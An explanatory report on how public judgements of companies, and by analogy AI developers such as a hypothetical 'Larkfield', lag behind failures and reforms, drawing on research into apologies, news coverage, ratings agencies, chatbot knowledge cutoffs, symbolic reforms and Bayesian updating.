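Jonathan Bundy, Farhan Iqbal and Michael Pfarrer looked for the difference between failures of competence and failures of integrity in press coverage of real companies. Bundy describes the study in ASU News' *When companies say 'sorry,' it doesn't always help their reputation*. They used 241 cases of unintentional accounting errors as failures of competence. For failures of integrity, they used 74 cases in which a company faced a fine of $50,000 or more from the US Environmental Protection Agency.

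They recorded whether each company had apologised, made an excuse or denied responsibility. They then measured how 50 leading American newspapers portrayed the company over the following seven days, using a computer program to search articles for words that signalled a good reputation for capability or for character.

Apologies helped only when the crisis threatened a company's reputation for ability. Bundy thinks that in those cases an apology signals that the company accepts responsibility and is fixing the problem. In other cases apologies worked less well, and some did harm. Bundy's explanation, much like Kim and colleagues', is that a company that apologises for an integrity failure admits that it lacked integrity, which people take as a reason not to trust it in future.

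Part of this may have a simpler explanation. Once a company has apologised, a journalist can report the wrongdoing as a fact, but if the company denies it, she has to call it an allegation. The wording of the articles would then become harsher after an apology even if no reader thought worse of the company. Companies also choose their own responses, and those facing the strongest evidence may be the most likely to apologise. A pollution fine is also not always a sign of bad character, since a leak can result from poor maintenance.

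The same response can also please some audiences and offend others. Bundy gives the example of Exxon Mobil, which in 2009 was on a magazine's list of America's best corporate citizens and ranked first in its industry in *Fortune*'s survey of admired companies. That year it lost a case over contaminated groundwater in New York City, with damages of more than $100 million, but denied responsibility. It kept its *Fortune* ranking but dropped off the list of good citizens. Bundy suggests that investors liked the defiance more than socially minded observers did, though the contamination alone could explain the drop.

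Seven days of coverage can't show what an apology does over several years, and Bundy suspects that denial does a company more harm in the long run. He contrasts Nike, which at first blamed its suppliers for sweatshop labour and later took responsibility for conditions in its supply chain, with BP, which he thinks went on deflecting blame after its oil spill. He says that Nike now has a lot of goodwill on the issue and that BP's reputation still suffers. These are only two cases, and he already knew their outcomes when he chose them.

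There is little research on the longer term. Vassallo, Seo and Ansari (2024), in *Reputation-Damaging Events Over a Long Time Horizon*, observe that existing models of reputation repair mostly cover isolated events over short periods, although firms suffer many such events over the years. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Reputation management* gives the example of Boeing, which has had a series of setbacks since the crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019. It is hard to tell how much of the public's distrust of such a company comes from old failures and how much from new ones. The students in Kim and colleagues' study answered right after reading about the case, so their answers could not show how a reputation fades or recovers over years of better conduct.

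### When a good reputation helps and when it hurts

When a well-regarded organisation fails, some people give it the benefit of the doubt, while others judge it more harshly because they expected better. Zavyalova, Pfarrer and colleagues review evidence for both reactions in *Reputation as a Benefit and a Burden?* (2016). For example, well-regarded companies' share prices held up better after disappointing earnings, but well-regarded carmakers lost more market share than others after severe recalls.

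Zavyalova and colleagues think the reaction depends on how far people identify with the organisation, or treat it as part of who they are. They studied donations to American universities that had committed major violations of college sports rules between 1999 and 2009. They measured the extent of the wrongdoing by the number of rules broken, and compared donations from former undergraduates with those from people who hadn't studied there.

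As rule violations increased, universities with a high reputation received less from outside donors than other universities did, but more from their own graduates. An exploratory analysis suggested that graduates also eventually began to withdraw their support as the violations mounted. Zavyalova and colleagues argue that outsiders pay more attention to a scandal at a famous university and feel more let down by it. In their account, outsiders have little attachment to offset this disappointment, whereas graduates have goodwill towards the university and an interest in thinking well of it.

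Donations are an imperfect measure of judgement, because a graduate may accept that her university broke the rules and still give more to help it through the scandal. But the study offers one way to reconcile the findings that companies with good reputations sometimes escape punishment for a decline and sometimes attract heavy criticism. The reaction may depend on how loyal people are to the company, and the reporters who covered Toyota's recalls so thoroughly had no particular loyalty to Toyota.

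An AI developer also has loyal supporters, such as employees, investors and enthusiastic users, who may keep defending it long after journalists and officials have lost confidence. The assessment lag that a researcher measures after a decline would therefore depend on whom she asked.

### Two readings of a late system card

Suppose Larkfield has promised to publish a system card with every model. It releases a model on 1 June but doesn't publish the card until 13 July. One critic thinks Larkfield is disorganised and gave nobody the job of finishing the card on time. Another thinks managers held the card back until reviews of the new model had appeared, because it contained an embarrassing test result.

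Larkfield then publishes its next three cards on release day, which should largely satisfy the critic who suspected disorganisation. If she started at even odds, and a well-organised developer publishes on time in 90% of cases and a disorganised one in 40%, she should now be about 92% confident that Larkfield is well organised.

The other critic has learned much less. A developer that delays only embarrassing cards might still publish promptly 75% of the time. If a candid developer does so 90% of the time, three prompt cards raise her confidence in Larkfield's candour from 50% to only 63%. She would learn more from a single prompt card that contained a result damaging to Larkfield, because a dishonest developer would have delayed it.

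Dated records of the original tests, checked by someone outside the company, could help show which critic was right about the delay. If the testers had the embarrassing result by 20 May, the suspicion of concealment becomes much stronger. If they didn't finish until 10 July, Larkfield had no complete set of results to hide on 1 June, but it would then have released the model before it finished testing, a different and possibly more serious failure.

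An apology for poor organisation would probably reassure the first critic, but the second might see it as a cover story. Larkfield could also dismiss the manager responsible or set up an oversight committee. Kim and colleagues list both as responses that only organisations can make, and leave the question of when they restore trust to later research.

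## How do news reports, ratings and chatbots carry old findings forward?

People with no grudge against a developer can still hold an outdated view of it, because most of what they know about it comes from reporters, rating agencies and chatbots. Each of these sources adds some delay, even when all its information is accurate.

In the Larkfield example, a former engineer told a newspaper in May 2026 that the company had cut back its reviews of AI-written code. Suppose Larkfield's managers respond by restoring full review one team at a time between July and December. The interview is a news story, but the reform is so gradual that nothing an editor would print happens on any single day. In March 2027, a reporter covering Larkfield's latest funding round mentions as background that a former engineer accused the company last year of cutting back its reviews. That statement is true and will remain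 true. The reporter can copy it from the newspaper's archive in seconds, but updating it could take days because the reporter would have to find out what Larkfield does now.

Critics' lists of a company's failures have the same weakness. Critics add each new failure and have no reason to delete the old ones, since they did happen. The list doesn't get shorter when the company improves, so only a reader who checks the dates will notice that new entries have stopped.

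Repetition can also make old evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the engineer would be three times as likely to make her accusation if Larkfield were skipping reviews as if it weren't. A reader who starts at even odds should become 75% confident that Larkfield was skipping reviews. But a reader who mistakes five articles repeating the accusation for five independent witnesses will triple those even odds five times and become more than 99% confident.

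### News coverage after a failure

*Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) summarizes research on how editors select news and reports that negative, large and unexpected events tend to reach the front page. A gradual reform has none of these qualities, so it is less likely to appear there.

Readers' tastes also push editors, though weakly, towards negative headlines. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed experiments in which Upworthy, a website famous for clickbait, randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. Across 12,448 of these experiments, with 53,699 headlines, each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These percentages are relative to an average click rate of only 1.39%, so one negative word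 added about 32 clicks for every 100,000 times a headline appeared.

The experiments varied a story's wording, not its subject. They give an editor a slight reason to put a gloomier headline on an article about Larkfield, but they don't show that readers would ignore an article about its reform.

In *Managing the Message*, Zavyalova, Pfarrer and colleagues (2012) studied how the press treats companies after a failure, using about 37,500 newspaper articles and blog posts about 45 American toy companies. Between 1998 and 2007, 21 of the companies recalled more than 56 million toys. A computer program classed each article as positive or negative by counting emotional words. When a company recalled an extra 635,000 toys (one standard deviation), slightly more than two additional negative articles about it appeared in that quarter and the next. The effect is small, since the average company had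 31 more positive articles than negative ones, but Zavyalova and colleagues argue that a little bad press stands out because business coverage is usually favourable.

Competitors' recalls may also have worsened a toy company's press coverage. When competitors recalled an extra 3.5 million toys, about 1.5 more negative articles appeared about the company, although this result was only marginally significant. If the same pattern holds for AI, a developer's coverage could get worse without any change in its own practices.

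The companies' responses also affected their coverage. A recall did less damage when the company announced corrective steps, such as changing its manufacturing or halting shipments, and more damage when it announced charitable gifts, prize draws or awards. In June 2000, Hasbro recalled nearly nine million toys. It announced the winners of an award for courageous teenagers the next day and never mentioned the recall in its press releases.

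This is encouraging for companies that reform, because it suggests reporters can tell a repair from a distraction. However, Zavyalova and colleagues counted only the steps that companies announced in the quarter after a recall, while the recall was still news. Their study doesn't show how the press would treat a reform like Larkfield's, which was spread over six months and never announced.

They also tested whether older recalls still affected the tone of coverage, giving each recall less weight the longer ago it happened. After accounting for the tone of recent coverage, they found no significant effect from older recalls. About 19% to 30% of any unusually good or bad tone carried over into the next quarter, depending on the statistical model. Even at 30% a quarter, less than 1% would remain after a year.

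So the press may forgive companies faster than the point about background paragraphs suggests. But tone is a limited measure of whether the press still repeats old findings, because an article can be positive about a company's new product and still mention the old recall near the end. A reader who wants to know whether the company is safe may remember only the recall.

### Ratings that summarise the past

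In *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2008) tested the environmental ratings of KLD, an American agency whose scores guided more than $10 billion of investment. KLD gave each company yes-or-no marks for seven "strengths", such as pollution prevention, and seven "concerns", such as substantial emissions. They compared these marks with government data on emissions, fines and spills for 588 companies from 1991 to 2003, and published the study in an economics journal in 2009.

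KLD's concern ratings reflected companies' past emissions fairly well. KLD flagged an emissions concern at 81% of the 31 companies with the highest total emissions, but at only 53% of the 32 with the highest emissions relative to sales.

The concerns also helped predict later conduct. On average, each additional concern was associated with 69% higher penalties two years later, or 50% higher after accounting for the company's earlier penalties. The strengths, which were supposed to reflect good management, predicted neither pollution nor violations. A company that had recently improved its management would have hoped to gain a strength, but strengths were less informative than concerns.

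Most of the predictive power in the ratings was already available in the companies' old records. Chatterji and colleagues first took account of each company's industry and size and of the year, and then compared how much of the variation in emissions they could explain with different information:

| Additional information | Variation in emissions explained (adjusted R²) |
|---|---|
| KLD's ratings | 74.5% |
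| The company's past emissions | 83.1% |
| Both | 83.2% |

Anyone who already knew a company's past emissions therefore learned almost nothing more about its emissions from KLD. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that KLD should have given more weight to the past and recorded it in more detail than yes or no.

This is largely a good argument for judging polluters by their old conduct. But emissions differ so much between companies that a heavy polluter could halve its emissions and still be one of the worst in its industry. Its old record would still be a good guide to its rank but would miss the improvement. So a rating that predicts well across companies may not detect change within one of them.

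Suppose an agency rates 100 companies by repeating last year's grades. If 90 of them haven't changed, the agency will be 90% accurate, but it will be wrong about the only ten that needed new ratings. If 60 had changed, it would be only 40% accurate.

Chatterji and colleagues reach a similar conclusion mathematically. In their model, an agency should rely mostly on past results if those results are similar from year to year, or if its measure of current management is very noisy. AI developers are hard to rate this way because their old results go out of date quickly and outsiders have poor evidence about their current management.

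A rating can rest on data older than its date suggests. The US government took about two years to publish emissions data, so Chatterji and colleagues matched a 2002 rating with emissions from 1998 and 1999. If another agency's 2004 rating had cited that one, its readers would have been relying on emissions data at least five years old. The same could happen with a safety index that draws on an older tracker of AI developers' policies.

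Others then act on the rating. KLD dropped Coca-Cola from one of its indexes in July 2006 over concerns about the company's labour and environmental practices in developing countries. TIAA-CREF, a large American retirement fund, then sold more than 50 million Coca-Cola shares, and campaigners used KLD's decision to support complaints they had been making for years. Anyone who treated the sale as independent confirmation of KLD's judgement would have counted that judgement twice.

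A poor rating can become outdated partly because it prompts the company to improve. *Shamed and Able* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2007) found that environmental performance improved more at companies that had received poor initial ratings from the agency KLD than at other companies, according to Duurzaam Ondernemen, a Dutch website on sustainable business. Embarrassment may have driven some of the poorly rated companies to improve. Others might have improved anyway, because a company first rated after an unusually bad year will probably do better the next year. Either way, KLD would need to update its poor ratings especially often.

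### When wrongdoing is forgotten

People can also forget old failures, rather than repeat them for too long. In *On the Forgetting of Corporate Irresponsibility*, Mena, Rintamäki and colleagues (2016) argue that this often happens with serious corporate wrongdoing, and that the company sometimes helps people forget. One of their examples is HealthSouth, an American hospital company whose chief executive was accused in 2003 of inflating profits by $1.4 billion. New managers removed every trace of him from the headquarters and website, and the company later rebuilt its reputation.

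Mena and colleagues use the term *forgetting work* for efforts to weaken or change what people remember about an event. Soon after the event, a company may play down the harm or blame a supplier. Later it may silence people who keep bringing it up, or remove documents and monuments that remind others of it. At an oil field in San Luis Obispo, California, site managers repeatedly lied to the media about a large spill, and employees kept quiet about it for nearly 40 years. Owners of Australian steelworks, during what they called redevelopment, removed memorials to workers killed in accidents there.

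These cases show that forgetting happens, but not how often. Mena and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate a theory, and a scandal that everyone has forgotten is unlikely to appear in any sample. *Forgetting corporate irresponsibility* (2024) adds a case study of the Kalamazoo River oil spill, in which the company's political activities gave it the power to silence people who might have kept the memory alive.

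Their theory suggests that people will remember a failure longer if it caused great harm, received a lot of attention and was clearly one company's fault. Organised campaigners and plentiful, consistent documents should also help people remember it. People should forget sooner if the failure was one of many in the industry. Zavyalova and colleagues' results fit this last prediction, since a recall did less damage to a toy company's coverage when its competitors were recalling toys too.

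Mena and colleagues also expect people to forget sooner when a company quickly accepts responsibility and makes real changes. This is their only condition that depends on whether the company fixed the problem; the others concern how memorable the failure was and who has an interest in recalling it. A spectacular failure can therefore count against a company long after it has reformed, and a minor one can be forgotten even though its cause remains.

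Forgetting can also make the next failure more likely. Mena and colleagues argue that as outside pressure weakens, a company's staff gradually relax the precautions they adopted after the last accident. They write that before the Rana Plaza factory collapsed in 2013, garment factory managers in Bangladesh had actively forgotten factory collapses in 2005, 2006 and 2010 and a deadly fire in 2012.

On this theory, the public would probably forget the Larkfield engineer's accusation within a year or two, because it caused no visible harm. But the article would stay in the newspaper's archive, where search engines and developers collecting text to train chatbots could still find it.

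### Why a chatbot may repeat a superseded account

A chatbot's answers come from a language model trained on a huge collection of text that ends at some date, called the model's *knowledge cutoff*. *LLMLagBench* (2025) explains that major updates to models are rare, so a model normally keeps the same cutoff until its developer releases a new model. If the training text ends in June 2026 and people are still using the model in December 2027, its built-in knowledge is 18 months old and would include the accusation against Larkfield but none of the reform.

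Cutoff dates are only a rough guide to this delay. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's answers may reflect events up to a few months after its stated cutoff. It also finds that cutoffs are moving closer to release dates, so new models are less outdated at release than earlier ones were.

A model can also miss a change that happened before its cutoff. If 100 pages in its training text mention the accusation against Larkfield and only two mention the reform, the accusation may well dominate its answer. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked a version of Llama 2 (cutoff September 2022) who owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020. It named Toshiba, but the owner by then was Sharp. A plausible explanation is that older pages about Toshiba's ownership outnumbered newer ones about Sharp's, though the researchers didn't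 test this.

The Dynabook question was one of 3,511 that Elbadry and colleagues put to six models. The questions were about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations, and owners, with dates from 2010 to 2026. The models gave outdated answers as fluently and confidently as correct ones, so a user could not tell them apart by the wording.

Software that checks a model's confidence also failed to reliably detect outdated facts. Elbadry and colleagues scored several detection methods on how often they ranked an outdated fact above a current one, where guessing would score 50%. Methods based on the model's uncertainty, or on internal signs that an answer was correct, scored between 49% and 57%. A simple classifier they trained to detect outdated facts from the model's internal activity scored between 83% and 95%. The models therefore contained information about which facts had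 changed, but their answers didn't reflect it.

This matters for chatbots that can search the web, because some search only when the model's confidence appears low. They will not search if its confidence in an outdated fact is high. Elbadry and colleagues report that using their classifier to decide when to search gave comparable accuracy with fewer searches. However, they tested fairly small models with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024, and a newer chatbot that searches more often may make fewer of these mistakes.

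Search results may be old too. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) examines cases in which outdated search results cause a model to get a question wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tests whether a model can find the most recent value that still holds when given several dated documents that contradict each other, in no particular order. A chatbot asked about Larkfield would face a harder version of this task, because the newest article might be the one about the funding round, which repeats the old accusation under a 2027 date.

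Most questions about safety require judging evidence, so they are more like medical questions than questions about who coaches a team. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested models on 512 medical questions whose accepted answers had changed. Llama 3.3, the most up to date of the models, scored only 7.4 points higher when marked against the latest answers than against the outdated ones.

Neither the medical questions nor those of Elbadry and colleagues tested chatbots' answers about companies' safety, which would be harder to mark. A football club normally has one head coach at a time, and Elbadry and colleagues could look up the exact dates of each coach's tenure in Wikidata, a public database. A researcher could similarly test chatbots on developers' published commitments by asking whether a safety framework still contains a particular promise. Answers about practices would be much harder to check,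 because outsiders can seldom tell when a practice changed.

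## When is it reasonable to discount a claimed reform?

Outsiders can seldom see whether a developer has changed its practices, so a critic who keeps her old opinion after hearing of a reform may be reasoning well. How much she should change her opinion depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if the reform were real than if it were not. Much of what companies publish about themselves is weak evidence, because a company that had changed nothing could publish it too.

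### Policies adopted for show

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, plans and procedures because governments, investors or the public expect a proper organisation to have them. Following every procedure strictly would interfere with the work, so managers keep the formal policy and let daily activity go on much as before. Meyer and Rowan call this *decoupling*.

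Decoupling can last because few people look closely. Meyer and Rowan observe that decoupled organisations keep their goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. Hospitals, for instance, try to ignore information on cure rates. Accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often accept an organisation's credentials at face value. Meyer and Rowan expected this behaviour where results are hard to appraise, as in schools and research units, and the safety of an AI model is at least as hard to appraise.

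They did not regard decoupling as fraud. Staff may believe in the policy and try hard, informally, to make things work. A critic can therefore suspect decoupling at an AI developer without thinking that anyone there is lying.

Meyer and Rowan had developed the idea from qualitative research on schools. In *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, Westphal and Zajac (2001) tested it on large American companies. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, big investors pressed companies to show that managers served their shareholders. Many boards responded by approving programmes to buy back the company's own shares, which would return spare cash to shareholders instead of leaving managers to spend it. The programmes stated how many shares a company would buy but not when, so a company could announce one and then buy very few or none.

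A large percentage of companies that announced stock buybacks failed to carry them out, according to Kellogg Insight (2008), a business-school magazine that describes the research. Westphal and Zajac found that failure was more likely where top executives had power over the board, and where leaders had learned, from experience or from their contacts, that a policy could exist only on paper. Some companies may have had honest reasons to hold back, such as a shortage of cash, but that wouldn't obviously explain why failure was more likely where executives had more power.

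Shareholders were not good at telling symbolic reforms from substantive ones. *Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998), a study of more than 400 corporations over ten years, found that symbolic reforms of executive pay could win significant approval from the stock market and also deterred more substantive reforms. Crediting a reform too early can therefore do harm by relieving the pressure for a real one.

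*Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994), an earlier study by the same two researchers, examined which companies adopted long-term pay plans for their chief executives without using them. The practice was especially common at companies with powerful chief executives and poor past performance. Early adopters were more likely to mean what they announced, while later ones may have wanted mainly to look respectable. If AI developers behave similarly, a safety framework from one of the first companies to publish one is better evidence of reform than a framework from a company whose rivals all already have one.

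### What AI companies promised the White House

Companies that make the same promises can differ widely in how much evidence they publish of keeping them. Wang and colleagues divided eight White House commitments, which cover matters such as testing, security and public reporting, into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies that had signed all eight. On average, the companies had published evidence of meeting 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

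All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. Only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme for detecting insider threats. The companies averaged 17% for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model and that a thief could copy, and 11 scored zero.

Some scores may be too low because they count only what companies disclose. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their security. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company satisfied each security indicator, so the others could probably disclose more than they do.

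Some scores are too generous. Many companies received full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images because they don't make models that produce either. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

### How far each piece of evidence should move an opinion

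Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a critic should change her mind. She starts with the odds that a reform is real, and multiplies them by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the reform is real ÷ probability of the evidence if it is not)

Suppose a critic thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer's reform is real, which is odds of 3 to 7. The developer then publishes a new safety framework. The critic thinks a reformed developer would do so with probability 0.9, and an unreformed one with probability 0.6 because publishing a document takes little effort. Later the developer passes an outside audit, which she thinks a reformed developer would pass with probability 0.8 and an unreformed one with probability 0.2.

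| Evidence | Probability if the reform is real | Probability if it is not | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the reform is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 30% |
| New framework | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 39% |
| Passed audit | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 72% |

The framework barely changes her opinion, even though a reformed developer would almost certainly publish one. If the developer had failed the audit, her estimate of the chance that it had reformed would have dropped from 39% to 14%.

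These numbers are invented, but they show why a published framework is weaker evidence of reform when unreformed developers publish them too. In the early days, when an unreformed developer might have had only a 20% chance of publishing a framework, publishing one would have raised the probability that a developer had reformed from 30% to 66%. Once every developer publishes a framework, reformed or not, another one leaves that probability at 30%.

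The calculation also assumes that the audit tests something new. Audits of AI developers differ greatly in how much the auditor can see. If the auditor only checks that the framework exists and covers the right topics, an unreformed developer will pass as easily as a reformed one. The critic should then stay at 39%, because treating the pass as a second piece of evidence would count the framework twice.

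Two people can also draw different conclusions from the same evidence without either of them lagging. Someone who started at 10% would reach 40% after the framework and the audit, while someone who started at 60% would reach 90%. They disagree about what the developer was like before then.

How confident people should be in a reform before acting on it depends on the consequences of being wrong. A bank choosing a supplier might consider it four times as bad to trust a sham reform as to reject a genuine one. It should then keep its restrictions until the chance that the reform is real exceeds 80%, so 72% would not be enough. A journalist deciding only whether to mention the audit result has no such reason to wait.

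### Repeat offenders and the starting figure

A critic should base her starting figure on evidence, and the nearest thing to a base rate comes from research on companies that break the law. *Avoiding the Consequences of Repeated Misconduct*, a working paper by Moore, Stuart and Pozner (2010), cites older data suggesting that more than half of companies break the law and that about half of those do it again. It also cites a study of almost 600 of the largest American public companies, in which 38 companies accounted for 52% of the violations charged over two years. An offence by one of those 38 was a poor reason to expect better conduct from it afterwards.

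Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s “Déjà vu All Over Again” for Corporate Crime* reports more recent figures from the US Department of Justice, in which between 10% and 20% of the department's significant corporate settlements and convictions involve a company that has had one before. This is the share of new cases that involve a past offender, not the share of offenders that offend again. What it implies about past offenders depends on how many of them there are. If they made up 1% of all companies and 15% of new cases, a past offender would be about 17 times as likely as another company to appear in a new case. Part of the difference would come from size, because larger companies have more staff who might break the law.

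*Soft on Corporate Crime*, a report by the American campaign group Public Citizen, examines agreements that let a company avoid prosecution in return for cooperating and putting things right. The Justice Department later brought new criminal enforcement actions against 38 companies that had signed one, and 24 of them received at least one more such agreement. Public Citizen concludes that the agreements don't stop companies from offending again. They didn't stop these companies, but calculating how often they fail would also require counting the companies that signed one and stayed out of trouble.

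A Justice Department memo of September 2022, discussed in Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Monaco Memo Reverberates in SEC Approach to Recidivism* (2022), treats repeat offending as a possible sign that a company lacks a proper compliance culture or safeguards. The department may be harsher when new misconduct reflects a failure to fix the causes of the old. Prosecutors also give older cases less weight and particularly dislike repeated agreements that involve the same conduct, people and parts of the company, according to the law firm Covington (2022).

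The last of these is a sensible rule for critics of AI developers too. If the managers who presided over an old failure still run the same team, a critic has reason to start well below 30%. If they have left and the developer has rebuilt the team, the old failure is less informative. But none of the legal figures is the right number for an AI developer, because most of what worries critics about these companies is not a crime.

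### Why quiet years prove little

A developer may point out that nothing has gone wrong since its reform and ask critics to judge it by results. Larkfield's three years without a serious failure were weak evidence of reform, and such years are weak evidence even when a reform prevents most incidents. Suppose serious incidents occur at random, at a rate of 0.2 a year without the reform and 0.05 a year with it. The chance of a year without an incident is then 82% for an unreformed developer and 95% for a reformed one, so each such year multiplies the odds that the developer has reformed by only 1.16 (0.95/0.82).

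A critic who started at 30% would be at 33% after one such year, and would need about 5.6 such years to reach 50%. This is an optimistic case, because the reform prevents three quarters of serious incidents and the calculation assumes that every incident becomes public. If only half do, she would need more than 11 years. The developer will have replaced its models many times by then, so much of her evidence will concern systems no longer in use.

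At these rates, a single incident divides the odds that the reform is real by four, and it takes more than nine quiet years to make up for it. An incident soon after a passed audit would bring the critic from 72% back to 39%, the same level as before the audit. It wouldn't prove that the reform was a sham, though, since even a reformed developer would have an incident every 20 years on average.

Minor faults are more informative than serious ones because they happen more often. Suppose an unreformed developer averages four a year and a reformed one averages one. A year with only one minor fault then multiplies the odds that the reform is real by about five, so a critic who thought it 30% likely should now think it 68% likely. But this works only if somebody counts faults the same way before and after the reform. A developer that starts looking harder for faults will find more, so better practices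 may raise its count.

### Telling excess delay from due caution

If a critic is sometimes right to wait, outsiders need a way to tell when she has waited too long. In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) studied when people are too slow to recognise a change and when they are too quick. They showed 40 people at the University of Chicago a series of red and blue balls on a computer. The program drew the balls from a mostly red urn at first, but before any draw it could switch permanently to a mostly blue one. After each ball, participants estimated the probability that the switch had happened. They knew how much the two urns differed and how likely a switch was before each draw.

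Both facts should have changed their answers a lot. If the urns are 60% and 40% red and the chance of a switch is 2%, a blue ball on the first draw raises the probability of a switch to only 3%. If the urns are 90% and 10% red and the chance of a switch is 20%, a blue ball raises it to 69%.

The participants responded to these differences, but not nearly enough. They paid attention mainly to the colour of the balls and too little to the process that produced them, a bias Massey and Wu call *system neglect*. Where the urns differed most and switches were most common, a blue ball should typically have raised their estimates by about 23 percentage points, but it raised them by only about 12. Practice helped a little at first, but the bias persisted to the end of the session.

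In another of their experiments, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have started predicting blue once the mostly blue urn was the more likely source. On average, they started when the correct probability of this was only 11% if evidence was weak and switches were rare, but waited until it was 90% if evidence was strong and switches were common. The 90% figure somewhat exaggerates their slowness, because one ball from a very lopsided urn can raise the probability from far below 50% to far above it. Even so, the students overreacted in the first setting and underreacted in the second.

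*Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025) treats system neglect as an established finding. *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* reports a more recent experiment that found it again. Participants overestimated the strength of weak evidence and underestimated the strength of strong evidence.

People who judge AI developers may well make both mistakes. Developers change their practices often, so a critic who receives strong evidence of a change, such as the result of a thorough audit, is likely to revise her view too little. She is likely to revise it too much when a developer that has behaved the same way for years announces a new approach in a press release. The comparison is loose, because Massey and Wu's participants knew the exact probabilities, which nobody knows for a developer. Massey and Wu also predict only where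 people will react relatively slowly or quickly, not how quickly they will react overall.

A critic can still check her own judgment by working backwards. Suppose she put the probability that the developer had reformed at 39% before the audit and puts it at 45% after. She has multiplied the odds by about 1.27, whereas the example above multiplied them by four. If she agrees that a reformed developer would pass with probability 0.8, she must believe that an unreformed one would pass about 63% of the time. She may have grounds for that, perhaps because the developer chose the auditor and the questions. If she can't give any, she is waiting longer than the evidence justifies.

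### Does the chance to reform encourage wrongdoing?

Critics have another reason to be slow to forgive, which applies even when a reform is real. A company that knows it can repair its reputation after a scandal has less to fear from one. *Governance, Reputation, Crises and Recovery* (Noe, Rebello and Rietz, 2020) examined this problem with a mathematical model and a laboratory experiment.

In the model, a firm's controls either prevent the person who runs it from cutting corners or fail to, and only that person knows which. If the controls are weak, she can secretly use a cheaper production method and keep the savings, at the risk of making a bad product that reveals the weakness to everyone. The firm can then pay to reform its controls, which restores customers' trust if the reform succeeds.

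In a simple example with numbers that are not from the model, cutting corners saves an owner 10 but carries a 40% chance of a scandal that would cost her 30. Her expected loss is 12, more than she would save, so she behaves well. If a reform would win back half of what the scandal cost her, her expected loss falls to 6, and she gains by cutting corners.

Unlike an owner, a hired manager in the model doesn't share in any recovery after a scandal, because the owners dismiss her. The experiment supported this distinction. Adding the option to reform made participants cut corners more often, but the increase was significant only when owners ran the firm.

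The firms in Noe and colleagues' model make simple goods whose quality customers can see as soon as they have used them, so the size of the effect may be quite different for AI developers. But the result is more troubling than a warning about fake reforms. A successful reform in the model does fix the firm's controls, yet forgiving the firm can still weaken the incentive to behave well in the first place.

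Penalties can deter developers from cutting corners even when their later reforms are recognised. A critic can judge a developer's present safety separately from its responsibility for past failures, and a regulator can keep a penalty in place after the developer has improved. If the owner in the example faced an additional fine of 15 that she could not recover by reforming later, she would again expect to lose 12 from cutting corners. Dismissing the managers responsible has a similar effect on them. Customers and graders could then recognise the improvement without weakening the deterrent.

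### The cost of never updating

Developers have less reason to improve their safety practices if their grades are slow to reflect the improvement. Suppose that better safeguards would cost a developer 10, and that a better safety grade would bring in 4 a year from cautious customers over the next four years. If the grade changes at once, the developer earns 16, which more than covers the cost. If it changes after a year, the developer earns 12, which is still enough. After a two-year delay it earns only 8, and a developer that cared only about money would not add the safeguards. A grade that never changes gives developers no further reason to be careful, though they have others, including the law and their staff's convictions.

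It also gives a company little reason to avoid the next offence. Moore and colleagues compared 141 companies that had corrected their published earnings once with 141 that had done so more than once, treating the corrections as admissions of misconduct. The penalties were less severe for repeated misconduct than for a first admission. They think the first admission lowers people's expectations, so the next one disappoints them less, and they describe this as a licence to misbehave.

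A less alarming explanation is that investors who lowered their valuation of a company after its first admission may already have allowed for a second. In either case, the company had less to lose from a second admission. A critic who permanently gives a developer the lowest possible grade faces the same difficulty, because she can't lower the grade when the developer does something worse.

A critic therefore has to weigh the harm of waiting against the risk of being fooled, and the balance depends on what evidence is coming. Waiting three months for the results of a demanding audit does little harm to a developer that has really reformed, and the results could change the critic's mind completely. The same developer would suffer a great deal if the critic waited another five years to see whether anything went wrong, and the critic would learn less than from the audit.

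### Four questions for a developer that has failed

*After the Fall* (Pfarrer, DeCelles and colleagues, 2008) describes how an organisation might regain acceptance after a publicly known wrong. It divides the process into four stages. At each stage, the organisation has to answer a question to the satisfaction of its most important stakeholders, such as regulators, investors, employees and the press.

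| Stage | Question | What the organisation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | What happened? | Disclose the facts, investigate openly and cooperate with officials |
| Explanation | Why did it happen? | Accept responsibility and give an adequate and sincere account |
| Penance | How should the organisation be punished? | Accept a fair punishment without resisting it |
| Rehabilitation | What changes has it made? | Change how it works and give outsiders a matching account |

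The organisation can work on several stages at once, but Pfarrer and colleagues think it is unlikely to complete more than one at a time. People can't decide whether a punishment is fair, for instance, until they know what happened.

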